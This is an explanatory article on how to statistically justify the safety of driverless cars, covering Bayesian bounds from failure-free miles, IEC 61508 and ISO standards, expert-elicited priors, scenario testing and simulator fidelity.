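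The last row matters because, as Salako and Muhammad say, their examples do not translate a bound for a safety monitor into a risk for the whole vehicle. A monitor that makes ten decisions a second makes 1,440 per mile at 25 miles per hour. If it fails in at most 1.09 × 10^−8 of its decisions, it could still fail about 1,570 times in 100 million miles. At that rate, the car would match the human fatality rate only if at most one in 1,440 of these failures killed someone and nothing else caused a death. The safety case therefore needs separate evidence about how often a monitor failure leads to a death.

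### What the standards ask for

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For systems that seldom act, each level sets a range for the probability of failure per demand. For systems that act often or continuously, each level sets a range for the failure rate per hour. Abrahamsen (2010) puts the dividing line at about one demand a year, placing a safety valve in an undersea well below it and a car's brakes above it. The ranges apply to a complete safety function, and the standard sets no such numbers for software alone.

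The standard also allows "proven in use" arguments from past operation, as does the railway standard EN 50129. An annex to part 7 tabulates the operating experience needed for each level. For continuous operation, the 95% column follows a rule that Ladkin (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use" [Measuring Software]*, confirms: 3 × 10^X hours without a failure give 95% confidence in a rate of at most one failure per 10^X hours. Kalra and Paddock used the same classical calculation for cars. Level 3 allows at most 10^−7 failures per hour, so it requires 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3.4 years of continuous operation by 1,000 units.

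Ladkin (2016), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, warns against simply plugging numbers into this table. He considers the statistics workable if there are detailed logs of all the relevant parameters and no failures, including "masked" failures hidden by something else in the system.

An assessor with 90% prior confidence in a goal ten times stricter than the level 3 limit would need only 8.3 million failure-free hours under CBI. However, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) notes that various standards require classical confidence statements. A Bayesian result would not meet such a requirement, however cautious its prior.

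The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. Voting on the draft of part 1 ended on November 13, 2026, according to its catalogue entry from IEC (2026). The draft clarifies the standard's scope for artificial intelligence and distinguishes more clearly between the integrity level that a hazard requires and the capability that a design has achieved. Part 7 will have a revised annex on proven-in-use arguments, with new explanations and examples, according to its own entry from IEC (2026). Neither entry lists Bayesian methods among the major changes.

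A standard for a particular industry normally takes precedence over IEC 61508. These are the main ones for driverless cars:

| Standard | Edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Hazards from a system that works as designed but performs too poorly, such as a camera that low sun can blind |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Components that use artificial intelligence, including their training and test data |
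| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Automated driving as a whole, including monitoring after release |
| UL 4600 | 2022, the edition Salako and Muhammad cite | Reviewing the evidence behind safety claims for autonomous products |

ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D by how severe they are, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control them. The grade determines how rigorous the development and checking must be. itemis' *IEC 61508* explains that these grades do not convert directly into IEC 61508 levels, because the IEC levels do not account for the driver's control in the same way. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* compares ISO 26262's table for proven-in-use arguments with the IEC one.

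Neither these standards nor California's 2026 rules are known to require or explicitly accept bounds from sets of priors. A company could include such a bound in its safety case, but it would have to persuade the regulator to accept the method as well as the result.

A safety case could point to precedents that make this approach easier to defend, though none of them involves a set of priors. In their 2020 car study, Zhao and colleagues cite regulatory guidance that suggests the Jeffreys prior, so Bayesian methods with a single standard prior already have some official support. They also compare their model of two failure rates to long-established arguments that a new medical device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, or that a new European railway system is "globally at least equivalent".

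### Choosing the engineering goal

The goal ε and the prior confidence θ need different justifications. Engineers derive ε from the safety requirements for the whole vehicle and divide it among the components. The confidence θ is a judgement of how likely the finished product is to meet that goal.

Zhao and colleagues mention proposed goals of a hundredth and a thousandth of the human fatality rate. Such a strict goal is hard to believe in, and it shortens the test surprisingly little. The table applies their formula to a claim of parity with human drivers at 95% confidence, and gives the required distance in millions of miles without a death:

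| Prior confidence θ | Goal: 1/100 of the human rate | Goal: 1/10 | Goal: 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 33 | 36 | 66 |
| 0.9 | 69 | 76 | 137 |
| 0.8 | 144 | 159 | 286 |
| 0.5 | 273 | 300 | 540 |

When the assessor's prior confidence in the goal, θ, is 0.9, relaxing the goal from a hundredth to a tenth of the human rate adds only 7 million miles to the required test, while reducing θ from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 75 million. An assessor who is 90% sure of the stricter goal and 93% sure of the looser one should therefore use the looser one, which nearly halves the test mileage. A company that advertises the strictest possible goal may make its safety case harder to prove.

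### Evidence for the prior confidence

The most promising evidence comes from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that had no known safety faults after long use. The assessor starts from that fraction, lowers it to allow for doubts about the records, and raises it if the subsystem runs in simulation without failing.

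The stricter the goal, the harder it is to show that earlier products met it. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, eight successes in eight earlier projects would justify 90% confidence in the next one, but only if someone has established that all eight products met their goals. For a single car with a goal of a hundredth of the human fatality rate, that would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death at 95% classical confidence. For an industrial robot with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, it would take 30,000 miles, so a track record is much more useful for the robot than for the car.

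When records are not enough, the assessor can use formal expert elicitation, a structured procedure for turning experts' judgements into probabilities. The experts study the evidence about the design, the development team and the tests. They may then say how much various possible successes and failures would surprise them. Salako and Muhammad stress that the purpose is to make these judgements transparent, repeatable and less biased, since there is no objectively correct prior to discover. They cite as an example NUREG-1150, a study of nuclear risks in the United States, which used formal elicitation for quantities that lacked enough experimental or analytical evidence.

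Elicitation works best when experts can learn from their mistakes. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but an expert who is 90% sure that a car causes no more than one death in 9 billion miles will probably never find out whether that was right.

### Can anyone justify θ for a learned driver?

Engineers can check conventional software by tracing its design back to the requirements, but this doesn't work for a neural network that learned to drive from examples. Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes the network's failure probability harder to estimate. A sceptic could reasonably say that any value of θ for such a system is a guess, and that using it in a theorem only makes it look like evidence. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues still described finding suitable priors for driverless cars as an open problem.

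One reply is that the assessor has to defend only one or two probabilities, and can vary them to see whether the decision changes. Salako and Muhammad argue that the exact values do not matter if varying them over the range that experts consider reasonable makes little difference.

Suppose the experts' values for θ range from 0.8 to 0.9, and the goal is a hundredth of the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.76 deaths per 100 million miles if θ is 0.9, but 1.57 if θ is 0.8. The human rate is 1.09, so whether the car passes depends on which expert's value is used. After 150 million miles without a death, the bound is 1.05 even if θ is 0.8, so the car passes for every value in the experts' range.

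This reply is good when the experts roughly agree, but they may not agree about a learned driver. If one of them can reasonably say that θ is zero, the worst-case confidence is also zero, whatever the test record. The assessor would then have to rely on classical statistics or find better evidence.

Zhao and colleagues expect conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to be most useful when a verifiable safety subsystem backs up the learned software and can prevent accidents on its own, which is more plausible on a closed site than in city traffic.

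### Tests that match real use

A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions its engineers designed it for, such as city streets in dry weather. The operational profile also specifies how often each condition occurs. Two fleets of identical cars with the same design domain but different profiles will have different failure rates.

If the log records the conditions, an engineer can adjust for a new profile as in Popov's model, keeping the failure probability for each condition and changing only how often each condition occurs. Those frequencies also need evidence, and they change as cities build roads and start roadworks.

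### Why scenario tests need statistics

Companies use scenario-based testing so that they don't have to wait for dangerous situations to arise by chance. They construct situations they expect to be difficult and run them in a simulator, on a test track or on public roads. A "logical" scenario gives ranges for its parameters, such as a distance of 10 to 40 metres between the car and a pedestrian who steps out ahead of it, while a "concrete" scenario gives each parameter an exact value.

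To decide when to stop testing, engineers often measure coverage, the proportion of possible scenarios that they have tried. But the number of scenarios is enormous, and it depends on how finely the engineers divide the distances, speeds and weather conditions. Even a test suite with 100% coverage can leave the probability of a crash unknown. Zhao and colleagues argue that the decision to stop should depend on the remaining risk, which they propose estimating as the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile. They note that CBI could be used for this.

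Finding more faults does not necessarily make a car much safer. A study of large IBM systems found that over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", which would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing several of these may help less than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

Zhao and colleagues adapt a model from software testing to compare scenario tests with ordinary driving. Take a car with a single fault that causes a failure in one in 10,000 real situations, always within the same logical scenario. Engineers have a budget of 10,000 tests and fix the fault completely if they find it. They can sample situations as they occur on the road, or run 100 tests in each of 100 logical scenarios. Within each scenario, they choose situations with their real frequencies. The chance of missing the fault is then:

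| Share of real driving in the faulty scenario | Sampling as on the road | 100 tests per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 37% | 90% |

When the faulty scenario is rare, equal testing gives it ten times as much attention as it would get on the road, and the fault shows up in one test in ten. When the scenario is common, equal testing gives it a tenth of the attention, and the fault shows up in only one test in a thousand. Neither method is better in general. (A sentence in the paper gives scenario testing the lower remaining risk in the second case too, but the derivation implies the reverse.)

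Engineers can still estimate the overall failure probability from the scenario results if they know how often each scenario occurs in real use. If they used an algorithm to search for the hardest cases within each scenario, they also have to correct for how the algorithm chose those cases. They cannot use the raw count of failures from such a search in the formulas for road miles.

### How far to trust a simulator

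Simulated tests add another uncertainty, because a simulated car may fail more or less often than a real one. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called risk estimation fidelity. A simulator passes if, at a chosen confidence level, the failure probabilities estimated from simulated and real tests differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

In the paper's invented example, the tolerance is two percentage points and the required confidence is 95%. Near misses count as failures, and a car has 17 in 500 real scenarios, a failure rate of 3.4%.

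| Simulated tests | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the difference is within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| 2,000, after improving the simulator | 58 | 2.9% | just over 95% |

The improved simulator passes, so the engineers run 50,000 scenarios and get a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 3.0% for the failure rate in simulation. The 500 road tests give an interval of about 1.8% to 5.0% for the real car, and the extra simulations don't narrow it. The simulator's interval also excludes the 3.4% failure rate that the engineers observed on the road.

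The measure works worst for the most serious events. If the engineers count deaths instead of near misses, 500 road tests will almost certainly contain none, so a simulator that could never produce a death would match that record perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a match on a small sample does not prove a simulator is accurate, and that its physical models and development also need checking. They add that a simulated crash that could never happen on the road may be tolerable, but a real danger missing from the simulation could be catastrophic.

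They hope to develop a Bayesian version, in which the assessor states a probability that the real failure rate is no higher than the simulated one. The existing models for software updates could then combine results from simulated and real-world tests by treating the simulated car as the old version.

Those models would produce odd results here too. With the beliefs from the software update example (θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.95), 400 million simulated miles without a death would reduce the real miles needed from 112 million to 17 million. After 10 billion such miles, a distance Waymo had exceeded in simulation by 2020, the requirement would be back up to 111 million, because the simulated record would again be too good. To avoid this, the developer would have to justify confidence that the real car is no worse than the simulated one, whatever the simulated failure rate.
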